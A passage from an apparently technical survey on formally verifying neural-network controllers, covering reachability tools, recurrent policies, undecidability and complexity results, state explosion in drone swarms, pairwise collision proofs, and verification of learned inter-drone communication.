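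The cart-pole controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run contains 500 decisions. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures looser. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the starting box to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only from a starting box with 1% of the original width in each of the six uncertain quantities, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

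Even the full starting boxes are small. The unicycle's box is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. Covering a 10 by 10 area would take 40,000 such boxes for just one narrow range of headings and speeds, or more than three days of computing at 7 seconds per box.

How a network was trained can matter as much as its size. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same shape that steer a robot around an obstacle. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with an algorithm that adjusted the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first network and 2.3 seconds for the second, so an engineer who plans to verify a policy should consider verification when choosing the training method.

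The verification result can also depend on whether the controller is modeled as acting continuously or at intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, cannot model a controller that holds its output between readings, so it models the network as reacting continuously. Under that model, it found a run in which a pendulum controller violates its specification. The other three tools proved that the same controller meets the specification when it acts every 0.05 seconds.

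The 2026 category reused the 2025 benchmarks, and the set of problems solved hardly changed. The clearest progress was in speed. JuliaReach cut one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. A proof over 50 decisions is possible for a single quadrotor with a memoryless controller, but the drones in Farooq and Iqbal's grid task make 200 decisions each, and their policies have memory.

They also choose among five separate actions, while the quadrotor's network outputs continuous values. If an enclosure contains some states in which the policy chooses "left" and others in which it chooses "up", the verifier has to follow both actions. On the aircraft benchmark, CROWN-Reach checks at each step that all states in the enclosure lead to the same advisory. The tools also simplified the pilot's choices by fixing one rule for the whole flight. Following every choice would have required checking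 up to 3¹⁰ (59,049) sequences of accelerations in ten seconds.

### Policies that remember

The drones' policies keep their memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers that a recurrent network passes from one step to the next. If oₜ is the observation and hₜ the hidden state, the network computes an action and a new hidden state:

(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ).

Even to ask about one decision, the engineer now has to specify which hidden states X should contain. If X allows any values, the verifier may find a counterexample with a hidden state that no sequence of observations can produce. If X contains only hidden states sampled from simulation, the proof doesn't cover the ones the simulation missed. X should consist of the hidden states that real histories produce. To enclose that set, the verifier has to follow the closed loop from the start and treat the hidden state as part of the system's state.

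The enclosures can grow inside the memory too. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with a single remembered number z, which starts at 0, and two inputs between 0 and 1:

zₜ₊₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + zₜ).

The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0. Interval analysis bounds the two terms separately, with the first in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 2], so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps.

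When bounds are too loose to settle a question, Hosseini and colleagues translate the whole run into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable for every time step, which is 1 if the unit is active at that step and 0 otherwise. This translation is exact, but a policy with 64 ReLUs needs 640 such variables for ten steps, before counting any for the environment. The method first uses the interval bounds to find units that can only be active or only be inactive at a given step, and fixes their variables.

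Hosseini and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander in wind, controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. They asked whether the lander's tilt was below 6 degrees after a given number of steps. Using bounds alone, they could answer this in a fraction of a second for each of the first three steps, but not for any later step. With the exact method, step 5 took 50 seconds and step 10 took 396 seconds. An older tool, RNSVerify, took 8,649 seconds for step 5 and exceeded the 10,000-second limit at step 6.

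The improvement over RNSVerify is large, but ten steps is a short run. Verification time grew about eightfold between steps 5 and 10. If it kept growing at that rate, step 30 would take more than two weeks, and an episode in the grid task has 200 steps. The lander's equations contain trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results apply to the approximated lander.

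### When there is no deadline

Hosseini and colleagues write their properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same "always" and "eventually" operators as the drones' collision formula but no probabilities. A property must hold on every possible run. If the property has a deadline, such as "no collision within 200 steps", checking it is decidable for systems built from linear pieces, because the run can be written as a finite program like the one above. They prove that checking properties without a deadline is undecidable.

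The proof uses the fact that a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The environment only copies the network's output into its next input. Deciding whether one of the outputs will ever exceed a certain value is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case. The construction needs only one agent, so the difficulty arises even without a team.

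A policy without memory may not avoid the problem, because the environment's state can hold the memory instead. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) store the machine's memory tape in the digits of two numbers in the environment's state. To read a symbol, they multiply one of the numbers by ten and take the whole part of the result. Hosseini and colleagues object that this whole-part function is discontinuous, so ReLUs, which can produce only continuous functions, cannot compute it.

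The result for memoryless policies probably stands. The objection is correct about the function in general, but the proof uses the function only on three ranges. The tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so multiplying the number by ten always gives a value between 0 and 0.23, 1 and 1.23, or 2 and 2.23. A continuous function can equal 0, 1 and 2 on these ranges respectively and increase in the gaps between them.

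Neither result prevents a proof about the drones. Both constructions store unlimited information in numbers with unlimited digits, while a drone's processor keeps a fixed number of digits and can be in only finitely many states. The grid task also ends after 200 steps, so its properties only need to be checked over those steps. The computation a proof requires is the more serious obstacle. Akintunde and colleagues show that even with a limited number of steps and a memoryless policy, the problem is PSPACE-hard when the environment can respond in several ways. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than the NP-complete question about a single decision.

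### Proofs that cover unlimited time

Undecidability rules out a method that always succeeds, but individual properties without a deadline can still be proved or refuted. The simplest of the three techniques Hosseini and colleagues use is a bounded search, which examines the first k steps. It can refute "the pole always stays up" by finding a run in which the pole falls, or prove "the pendulum eventually swings up" by showing that it does so within k steps in every run.

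A lasso search looks for a run that returns to exactly the same state, including the hidden state, without having reached its goal. The system could repeat that loop forever, which refutes the property that it eventually reaches the goal. The published algorithm reports a loop whenever a state reachable at one step was also reachable at an earlier step, but the two visits may belong to different runs. For example, a counter that starts at 0 or 1 and goes up by 1 each step can be at 1 at the start or after one step, but it never returns to an earlier value. Unless the software also checks that both visits belong to the same run, a reported loop does not refute the property.

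The third technique can prove that the system always stays safe. It looks for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. The proof succeeds if every state in the set is safe. The algorithm can build such a set by beginning with the starting states and adding the states reachable at each step until there are no new ones. It can also begin with all conceivable states and apply the dynamics until only safe ones remain.

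Hosseini and colleagues tried this on three recurrent policies for balancing a pole on a cart, starting with the cart in the centre and the pole upright. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, they proved in under 12 seconds that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever. A policy with one layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, although it has the same number of recurrent units. The algorithm took 41 seconds to determine whether the pole stays within one of the limits and more than two hours for another, and it ran out of time on the other two. A policy with a single layer of 16 units violated all four limits, and the algorithm found each violation within 3 seconds.

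For the pendulum, the question was whether it eventually swings up. The policies had 10 or 20 recurrent units, and the search went up to 20 steps. Three of the 12 questions timed out, all for the policy with two layers.

Their multi-agent experiment is the closest of these to a robot team. Two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of 8 units, move on a plane and try to cover an equal number of landmarks. The agents exchange no messages, and each observes the positions of all the others. The two properties checked concern whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there or keeps coming back, not whether the agents avoid colliding. The verifier handled runs of up to 9 steps, and its running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

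## Why does each added robot make verification so much harder?

Each added drone multiplies the number of situations the team can be in. The largest team in Farooq and Iqbal's grid task has seven drones, while the largest team that Hosseini and colleagues verified has four.

Two drones have 160,000 joint positions, and a third raises the number to 64 million. Researchers call this growth state explosion, and Farooq and Iqbal write it as |S|ᴺ.

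In Farooq and Iqbal's model, a drone's state consists of one of 400 positions, one of nine velocities and one of 128 current messages, so a single drone has 400 × 9 × 128 = 460,800 possible states.

| Drones | Joint positions | Time to list them at a billion per second | Joint states with velocity and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160,000 | under a millisecond | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 0.06 seconds | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
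| 5 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2.8 hours | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 7 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 52 years | 4.4 × 10³⁹ |

A model checker works on the graph of all joint states and the transitions between them, and this graph grows exponentially with the number of robots. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gives an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph. The algorithm is very fast for a given graph, but its running time still grows exponentially as robots are added.

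### Possible states and reachable states

Multiplying state counts includes many combinations of values that no run produces. A model checker has to check only the reachable states, which it finds by following transitions from the initial states. In Farooq and Iqbal's model, one drone has about 94 million possible states and a pair has about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ when all the bookkeeping variables are included. They report that PRISM found about 160,000 reachable states for the pair, because drones move only to neighbouring cells and the grid follows fixed rules.

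That figure is surprisingly low. Two drones that start in random cells already have 400 × 400 = 160,000 starting positions, so the figure can include few additional states for the different velocities, messages and clock values later in the run. Either the model that PRISM explored varies far fewer quantities than the 8.8 × 10¹⁵ implies, or the true number of reachable states is higher.

A uniformly random start allows every placement of the team, so reachability cannot reduce the number of joint positions. Five drones have 1.0 × 10¹³ joint positions before any of them moves. If they instead take off from fixed cells, each can be in at most 25 cells after three steps, so the team has at most 9.8 million joint positions at that point. If the policies are also deterministic, there is only one run, with 201 joint states. The size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how many starting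 situations the engineer wants the proof to cover.

Even the number of reachable states does not reliably predict how much work verification takes. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, ran the model checker MCMAS on robots that move along separate tracks and must stop in a goal region. MCMAS stores whole sets of states as compact logical diagrams instead of listing each state. It handled 30 robots, with 1.3 × 10²⁷ states, in 18 seconds. Sixty robots, with 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ states, took 868 seconds and about 65 gigabytes of memory, and for 90 robots the tool could not build the model within an hour.

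Each of these robots has its own track and affects the others only by making them wait before the next move, so their joint states form regular sets that are easy to describe compactly. Drones that share a grid and react to each other's messages would probably produce much less regular sets.

### Cases inside the network and situations outside it

State explosion is a separate problem from the NP-hardness of verifying a network. Verifying even one drone's policy is NP-hard, because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. State explosion comes from the many combinations of states the drones can be in together, so it would occur even if every drone followed ten lines of hand-written code.

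On a finite grid, a verifier can take each joint state, run every drone's network on the inputs that state produces, and record which state follows. Running a network is easy, so NP-hardness doesn't arise, and the amount of computation depends on the number of joint states. Farooq and Iqbal mention two tools, COOL-MC and VERINTER, that build finite models by querying a network in this way, but only for single agents.

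Memory makes this approach much harder, because the hidden state of a recurrent policy is part of the drone's state. A hidden state of only 64 numbers in the common 32-bit format has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values. The figures in the table don't include hidden states, so they are far too low for policies with memory.

The verifier can also describe the states by equations instead of listing them. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) translates a run of a fixed team over a fixed number of steps into a mixed-integer linear program. In its example, two aircraft each have neural networks that advise the pilot, and the verifier checks whether one pilot can keep the aircraft apart whatever the other does.

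Every ReLU needs its own variable at each step, as in Hosseini and colleagues' translation, so a swarm of N agents, each with n ReLUs, needs up to N × T × n variables for T steps. Five drones with 64 ReLUs each would need up to 64,000 variables for a 200-step episode. A sixth drone would add at most 12,800 variables, but it would multiply the number of patterns in the worst case by 2¹²⁸⁰⁰. The term |S|ᴺ no longer appears, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of drones, and now also with the number of steps.

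A solver can again rule out most patterns without trying them, but communication can now spread the errors in its bounds from one drone to another.

### Identical drones

Farooq and Iqbal's drones are identical in their abilities. If they also run the same network, it does not matter which of them is in which cell, and a verifier can treat all placements that differ only by swapping drones as one. Symmetry reduction, as this is called, leaves five drones with

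404 × 403 × 402 × 401 × 400 / 120 ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁰

placements instead of 1.0 × 10¹³. The saving cannot exceed 5! = 120, the number of ways to order five drones. For seven drones it is at most 5,040, which brings 1.6 × 10¹⁸ placements down to 3.4 × 10¹⁴. Listing them at a billion per second would then take four days instead of 52 years.

Treating identical drones as interchangeable reduces the number of placements to check, but that number still grows steeply. Even with this saving, going from five drones to seven multiplies it by almost 4,000. If each drone has its own separately trained weights, there is no saving, because swapping two drones changes what happens next.

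Symmetry also reduces the number of checks needed. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove, for their class of systems, that a property holds for every pair of identical agents exactly when it holds for agents 1 and 2. Renaming the agents turns any run into another possible run, so a failure for agents 4 and 7 would also appear as a failure for agents 1 and 2. For seven drones, one collision check would replace 21, one for each pair. The verifier would still have to model all seven drones, because the other five affect what drones 1 and 2 do.

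### Checking two robots at a time

Avoiding the joint model altogether reduces the computation even more. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, verify each pair of robots separately. The number of problems then grows roughly with the square of the team size instead of exponentially. For example, ten robots form 45 pairs.

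Their method works backwards from the collision because working forwards, by enclosing the positions a robot could reach, works poorly for avoidance. If a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, a convex enclosure of its possible positions spans both paths and therefore covers the obstacle, even though no path touches it. Rober, Everett and How (2022) had already developed the backward approach for a single robot in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*. They start from the obstacle and estimate the set of states from which the policy would drive the robot into it. They used this approach to prove a simplified ground robot safe in a case where the forward method failed.

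Two moving robots have no fixed obstacle to start from, so Dong and colleagues use the position of one robot relative to the other:

1. They define a collision as a relative position inside a small box around zero.
2. For a chosen direction, a mixed-integer program finds the most extreme relative position from which the two policies could bring the pair into the box at the next step.
3. They repeat this for several directions. The limits form a polygon that contains every relative position from which a collision can follow one step later.
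4. If the whole polygon lies inside the collision box, only robots that have already collided can be in collision at the next step.

The region outside the box is an inductive invariant, so robots that start apart stay apart at every later step. The verifier therefore does not have to follow the run for 200 steps.

A one-dimensional example shows why checking a single step is enough to rule out collisions in runs of any length. Suppose two robots on a line count as colliding when the gap between them is 1 or less, and their policies turn any positive gap d into 1 + d/2. Since d/2 is positive, the new gap is always greater than 1, so a pair that starts more than 1 apart never collides.

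In the real method, each program contains one copy of each of the two robots' networks, but those networks read the measured positions of the entire team. The program lets the other robots' positions take any value in the allowed region, so the proof for a pair covers every influence the others could have on it. Dong and colleagues can therefore prove that the whole team is free of collisions if every pair passes the test. The proof holds only if the robots never leave the region for which the programs were solved, which must be established separately.

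Their experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. One pair of networks learned from a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established collision-avoidance algorithm. The networks reproduced its outputs closely, but the polygon extended beyond the collision box, mainly where one robot was to the lower right of the other and their paths to their goals crossed. In simulations, the robots did collide from some of these positions. The method found this real fault in about 11 seconds but did not prove that the pair is safe everywhere.

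For the scaling test, Dong and colleagues used teams of 2 to 10 robots whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 units. Checking one pair took from 202 seconds in a team of two to 322 seconds in a team of ten. Checking all 45 pairs in the ten-robot team would take about four hours one after the other, or a little over five minutes with enough computers to check them all at once. The robots had not been trained to avoid each other, so the test shows how verification time grows but does not prove a ten-robot team safe.

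The drones in the grid task do not meet the method's conditions either. Dong and colleagues assume linear equations of motion, networks without memory, and robots that each receive a noisy measurement of the whole team's state. They leave policies for robots with only a local view, such as these drones, to future work.

### When safe pairs make a safe team

A team has a collision exactly when some pair in it collides, so proving that no pair can collide proves that the team can't have a collision. Each pair's proof must allow for everything the other drones might do, and a proof about two drones alone in the grid is much weaker than that.

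Suppose drone A hovers in cell 10 of a row and drone B moves from cell 12 to cell 11. If A and B are alone, A stays put and nothing happens. But if drone C approaches from the other side and enters cell 9, A moves away from it into cell 11, just as B arrives there. Any two of these drones would be safe without the third, because A would stay clear of C, and B and C would never come close to each other.

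Such conflicts cannot arise if the drones are far enough apart that none ever has to react to two others at once. Garg and colleagues report that pairwise proofs of collision avoidance extend to the whole team under assumptions of this kind, and they list conflicts among more than two agents as an open problem for pairwise verification. *Learning based Initialization Strategy for Safety of Multi Vehicle Systems* uses learned starting positions to make teams of at least four vehicles safer in practice, but it does not guarantee their safety.

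Dong and colleagues close the gap by letting the other drones be anywhere, but the proof may then fail because of placements that never occur in any run. To make it succeed, a designer may have to make the drones more cautious than they need to be. Garg and colleagues cite work in which a controller that considered the whole team completed more tasks than one that considered only pairs. Farooq and Iqbal instead estimate the other drones' behaviour from simulations, which is less pessimistic but makes the result depend on those estimates.

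Some properties of the group cannot be checked one pair of drones at a time. One is that the communication network stays connected. Three drones in a row, each 8 cells from the next, are connected through the middle one, although the two at the ends are out of each other's range. A rule that every pair must stay within range would forbid this harmless formation. It would be too weak to require only that every drone has a neighbour within range, because four drones could then split into two separate pairs.

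Garg and colleagues give an exact test for whether the team is connected. It uses a matrix, called the graph Laplacian, with each drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for every two drones in range of each other, and 0 elsewhere. The team is connected if and only if the second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is positive. For the three drones in a row it is 1, and for the two separate pairs it is 0. This eigenvalue depends on all the drones' positions together. If the designer fixes in advance which drones must stay linked, it is enough to keep each linked pair within a maximum distance, but the team can then no longer rearrange its links as it moves.

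Deadlock is also a property of the group. Three drones may meet at a crossing where A waits for B, B waits for C and C waits for A. If any one of them were removed, the other two could proceed, so checking the drones in pairs would find nothing wrong. Farooq and Iqbal require the probability of deadlock to be at most 2%.

### Proofs for a team of any size

An operator may add drones later or keep flying after losing some, but verifying that a team of five is safe does not show that a team of six is. Parameterised verification is the problem of determining whether a property holds for every number of agents. Checking a finite list of team sizes cannot establish this by itself.

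Whether a property holds for swarms of every size is undecidable in general. *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) credits this result to Apt and Kozen (1986). A row of robots can simulate a Turing machine if each robot stores one cell of the tape and hands control to its neighbours. A row of n robots can run the machine for as long as it needs no more than n cells. Some row is long enough to show the machine stopping if and only if the machine ever stops, so the question is undecidable for the same reason as a single agent's run without a deadline. Each row is finite and can be checked, but rows can be arbitrarily long, so no finite number of these checks covers them all.

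Verification is still possible for restricted kinds of teams, often by using a cutoff. A cutoff is a team size chosen so that if the property holds at that size, it holds for all larger teams. For Kouvaros and Lomuscio's robots on separate tracks, the cutoff equals the number of robots that the property mentions. They wanted to show that whenever one robot halts, it can be certain that every other robot is in the goal region. This property mentions two robots, so checking a two-robot model with 201 states, which took under 0.1 seconds, settled the question for every team size, including the 90 robots that the direct method could not handle.

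The proof depends on how little these robots interact. Deleting the extra robots from a run of a large team leaves a possible run of the small team. Robots can also be added to a small team without disturbing the others, because each added robot can copy robot 1. Neither step works for the drones in the grid task. If one drone disappears, the others receive fewer messages and may act differently, and a drone that copied another's position would collide with it.

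Cutoffs do not always exist, but Kouvaros reports that the exceptions he and Lomuscio found often involve impractical cyclic behaviour, in which the number of repetitions depends on the exact number of agents. Their tools have verified, for any number of robots, hand-written swarm algorithms for gathering in one place and for foraging.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended the approach to agents with neural networks. Each agent uses a network to perceive its surroundings, and an ordinary program then determines which actions the agent may take. All agents are copies of one template. An agent can tell which actions the team has just performed, but not who performed them or how many agents did.

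Because the number of other agents doesn't affect what an agent sees, one artificial agent can stand for any number of them. Kouvaros and colleagues call it the zero-one agent, and it records only whether any agent is in each local state. If the local states were health levels from 0 to 4, the record {1, 3} would mean that some of the others have health 1, some have health 3 and none has any other level. To check a property about m agents on all possible runs, the verifier needs only two models, one with m ordinary agents and one with the same m agents plus the zero-one agent. The property holds for every team of at least m agents if and only if it holds in both models.

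The test case was a game in which a colony needs guards. Guarding reduces an agent's health, resting restores it, and every agent suffers if nobody guards. The network had one input and two hidden layers of four ReLUs. Over three, four and five steps, two agents alone could not both survive, but with three or more agents there was always a run in which two survived. Checking three agents over four steps took half a second, while a direct check of six agents over the same four steps exceeded the one-hour limit.

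A safety property must hold on every run, but "There is some run in which two agents survive" describes only a possible good outcome. The corresponding safety claim in the experiment, that the agents always survive, was false from the first step because all of them might choose to rest. The experiment therefore contains no successful proof of safety for all team sizes, though the theory covers such proofs.

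The method also leaves out much of what makes a learned swarm policy difficult to verify. Here a program chooses the action, whereas in the drones' case the network does. An engineer might get around this by treating the chosen action as something the network "perceives" and writing a program that only carries it out. The restriction on what agents can observe is more serious, because the drones' observations include the number of neighbours, and the zero-one agent discards that kind of information.

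Covering every team size is also computationally demanding when each agent has many states. The zero-one agent's record is a set of local states, so 400 cells alone allow up to 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, different records, which is more than the number of joint positions of any team with up to 46 drones. Many of these records may be unreachable within a few steps, but the method is still better suited to agents with a handful of states than to drones on a large grid. It also handles only properties with a fixed number of steps and no probabilities, so it cannot verify a bound such as "at most a 1% chance of collision".

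## What does learned communication add to the difficulty?

In the team experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Hosseini and colleagues, the robots observe one another's positions directly. A drone in the grid task instead depends on messages that other drones' neural networks compute.

### A drone's inputs are other networks' outputs

For a single decision, choosing which messages to include in X raises the same problem as choosing which hidden states to include. A drone with four neighbours can receive 128⁴ (about 268 million) combinations of codes. If X contains them all, the verifier may report an unsafe decision that follows only from a combination the team never produces. Excluding such combinations avoids the false alarm, but the proof then assumes that the other drones' networks never produce them, and that assumption also needs a proof.

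An assume-guarantee contract makes this dependence explicit by stating what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when the assumption holds. Farooq and Iqbal suggest one for the drones, in which a drone sends a code m_avoid with probability at least 0.9 whenever another drone is within distance 3. A proof about the sender's network would establish this guarantee. A separate proof about the receiver's network would assume it and show that the receiver keeps clear, so neither proof would need to cover both networks.

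The suggested figure of 0.9 is fairly weak. If failures are independent, a drone that stays near another for ten steps could have a 65% chance of missing at least one warning. To support a collision limit of 1%, the receiver would have to remain safe when it misses single warnings. The sender also probably could not meet the contract, because a drone observes how many neighbours it has but not their distances. A single observation therefore does not distinguish a drone at distance 3 from one at distance 7.

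Contracts can also become circular, because the sender's behaviour depends in turn on the receiver's messages. Suppose two drones each guarantee to give way if the other does. Both guarantees hold even if neither drone ever gives way, since neither assumption is met. Circular reasoning of this kind is sound if each guarantee for one step relies only on earlier steps, because the proof can then proceed step by step from the start of the run.

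Farooq and Iqbal have not carried out such a proof. They replace the other drones with a statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The model distinguishes 48 situations by a drone's region of the grid, its number of neighbours and a distance, but not by messages. Adding message features changed the estimated collision probability by less than 0.03 percentage points. Messages therefore seem to have little effect on collisions in this task, so the collision result is weak evidence that the approach would work where safety depends on communication.

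### Who receives whose messages

The drones' positions determine which of them can exchange messages. Five drones form ten pairs, each in range or out of range, which allows up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 communication graphs. Seven drones form 21 pairs and allow up to 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. Geometry rules out some of these graphs. For example, one drone cannot be in range of six others that are all out of range of each other, because at least two of the six would be within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the first, and so would be in range of each other. If the drones run the same network and the property is the same whichever drone is which, symmetry reduction leaves at most 34 graphs for five drones and 1,044 for seven.

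For one fixed graph, the whole team unrolls into a single ordinary network. Let m be the part of a drone's network that computes its message and f the part that computes its action. If three drones are in a row and only neighbours are in range, then

a₁ = f(o₁, m(o₂))
a₂ = f(o₂, m(o₁) + m(o₃))
a₃ = f(o₃, m(o₂)).

This is a feedforward network with three observations as inputs, three actions as outputs, and three copies each of m and f. If m and f are ReLU networks, any of the single-decision verifiers can handle it. According to *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), Wu and colleagues verified job schedulers by unrolling them this way. The paper also covers NNV, a VNN-COMP tool that previously did not support graph layers.

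Unrolling covers one decision, but the graph can change at every step of a run, and the verifier has to follow every sequence of graphs that the drones' movements allow.

### Swarms of any size

A message-passing neural network applies the same rule to every node of a graph, whatever the graph's size. In each layer, a node adds up its neighbours' vectors, and a small network combines the sum with the node's own vector. A swarm has this form, with each drone as a node, if its drones share one policy and each adds up the messages it receives.

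Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can verify all message-passing networks that add up the vectors of all nodes to produce one output for the whole graph. No algorithm can decide in every case whether any permitted graph gives an output with a particular value when the permitted graphs can be arbitrarily large, nodes can have up to four neighbours, and the nodes' starting vectors can contain arbitrary positive integers.

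The proof uses a puzzle with dominoes, each with one word on top and another on the bottom. The solver has to lay dominoes in a row, using each as often as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same text. With the dominoes (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the order 1, 3, 1, 2 works, since both halves read aabbaaabb. No algorithm can determine for every set of dominoes whether a solution exists. A graph can spell out a solution letter by letter, and a network can compare each node with its neighbours and output zero if they fit together and a positive number otherwise. These outputs add up to zero only if the whole graph is a correct solution, so an algorithm that could determine whether some graph gives a total of zero would also solve the puzzle.

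The theorem does not apply to a team of at most seven drones, because the size of the graphs is limited. It also does not apply to a property of one node's output, such as one drone's action, if the number of neighbours per node is limited. Sälzer and Lange prove that this second case is decidable for graphs of any size, provided that linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs near the node and the outputs being checked. A network with k layers carries information across at most k links, so only finitely many arrangements of nearby nodes can affect the node's output. Their algorithm unrolls the computation on each arrangement into an ordinary neural network and verifies that network.

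Suppose each drone accepts messages from at most six others, has no memory and adds the messages up. Seven unrolled networks, one for each neighbour count from zero to six, would then cover one decision in a swarm of any size. With memory, information travels one link further at each step. After three steps, a drone's action may depend on up to 187 drones, even if the graph stays the same.

The problem also becomes much harder as the number of message rounds grows. *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) shows that the decidable case is NEXP-complete, as is finding a team's best joint policy, and that limiting each node to three neighbours does not make it easier. The construction arranges nodes in a binary tree whose leaves each hold one step of a long computation. Twenty rounds of messages can combine checks from about a million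 leaves. Sälzer credits the proof idea to the language model GPT-6 Astra.

Verification can become undecidable again when a node is linked to the whole swarm. Sälzer and Lange point out that verifying a property of a single node becomes undecidable if the specification can require some node to be connected to all others. A base station that receives messages from every drone, however many there are, would be such a node. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar result for networks in which each layer also sums the vectors of all nodes in the graph (global readout).

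These undecidability results assume exact numbers. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) studies quantised networks, which represent every number with a fixed number of digits, as real processors do. Verifying these networks is decidable but PSPACE-complete. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) covers quantised networks with global readout, a case that Sälzer lists as NEXP-complete. The table shows whether an algorithm can always determine if some graph, of any size, leads to a given output.

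| Output | Neighbours per node | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the whole graph | up to 4 is enough | exact | undecidable |
| One node | limited | exact | decidable, NEXP-complete |
| One node, with global readout | unlimited | exact | undecidable |
| One node | unlimited | fixed-width | decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| One node, with global readout | unlimited | fixed-width | decidable, NEXP-complete |

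### Attention is not piecewise linear

Exact ReLU methods work because a network becomes linear once the verifier has fixed every unit's phase. CommNet's plain average preserves this property, since dividing by a known number of neighbours is linear. TarMAC and the grid drones use attention, which computes the weight of each message from the inputs. In the usual form, called softmax, a score sᵢⱼ measures how well sender *j*'s message suits receiver *i*, and the weight is

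αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The network then multiplies this weight by the message vector zⱼ. Both factors vary with the inputs, so even after the verifier fixes every ReLU's phase, the problem still contains exponentials, a division and products of variables, which a linear program cannot represent exactly.

A verifier can compute bounds on the weighted sum of neighbours' messages, but loose bounds don't account for the fact that the weights add up to 1. If two neighbours both send the value 1, the weighted sum is exactly 1, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately between 0 and 1 gets the range [0, 2].

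Marzari and colleagues list α,β-CROWN as able to verify transformers, which are built around attention. They class it as sound but incomplete for these networks, and not directly applicable to trained policies. It had mixed results on small vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2025, but attention over at most six neighbouring drones is a smaller problem, so bounding a single decision may well be feasible.

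Farooq and Iqbal avoid the calculation by using a lookup table. They evaluate the trained attention for 20 distance ranges and 128 codes, sort the weights into four levels, and store the levels in the table. These match the levels of the real attention in 96.2% of test states. The table has an entry for every pair of distance and code, but softmax weights also depend on the other neighbours, so it does not cover every input that can occur, although Farooq and Iqbal say it does. For example, a drone's only neighbour always gets weight 1. If a second neighbour with an equal score arrives, the first neighbour's weight falls to ½, even though its distance and code have not changed. A table indexed by one distance and one code cannot represent both cases. The error probably does little harm here, since the verdicts were the same with two, four or eight levels.

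### Discrete and continuous messages

Continuous messages add many inputs to the verification of a single decision. In the continuous systems that Farooq and Iqbal compare with their own, each message has 64 numbers, so four neighbours add 256 inputs. A verifier that propagates bounds can cover all their values in one query, but the bounds may be too loose to reach a verdict. With discrete messages, it can check each combination of codes separately, treating the received vectors as constants. This takes 128 queries for one neighbour and 268 million for four, or about 11.7 million if all senders have equal weight and their order doesn't matter. Model checkers, by contrast, need a finite number of states, and Farooq and Iqbal say the advantage they measured for discrete messages is specific to this kind of tool.

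On the sender's side, a codebook creates jumps. A tiny change in a drone's observation can move its vector across the boundary between two entries, and the neighbours then receive an entirely different code. The boundaries themselves are easy to describe. A vector z is at least as close to entry e₁ as to entry e₂ when

|e₁|² − 2z·e₁ ≤ |e₂|² − 2z·e₂,

which is linear in z because the term |z|² cancels. An exact method can therefore treat the choice of code as up to 128 linear cases. This stops working if the drone still draws its vector from a bell curve in flight, as it does in training. Every code then has some probability, however small, so a proof about all possible runs has to allow all of them.

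A model of a network with a finite codebook may still use real numbers in the calculations before and after the message, so the codebook alone does not make the network quantised in the sense of the complexity results. Rounding those calculations too would make the whole system finite, but Sälzer and colleagues' PSPACE-hardness result shows that finiteness alone does not make verification easy.

### Someone has to decide what a code means

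A collision is defined by positions, so nobody has to interpret the messages to check for one. Other properties concern what the messages convey. Farooq and Iqbal want the rest of the team to learn of a target once a drone has found it, and write this as

P≥0.85 [ ◇ (found ⇒ ◇ team_aware) ].

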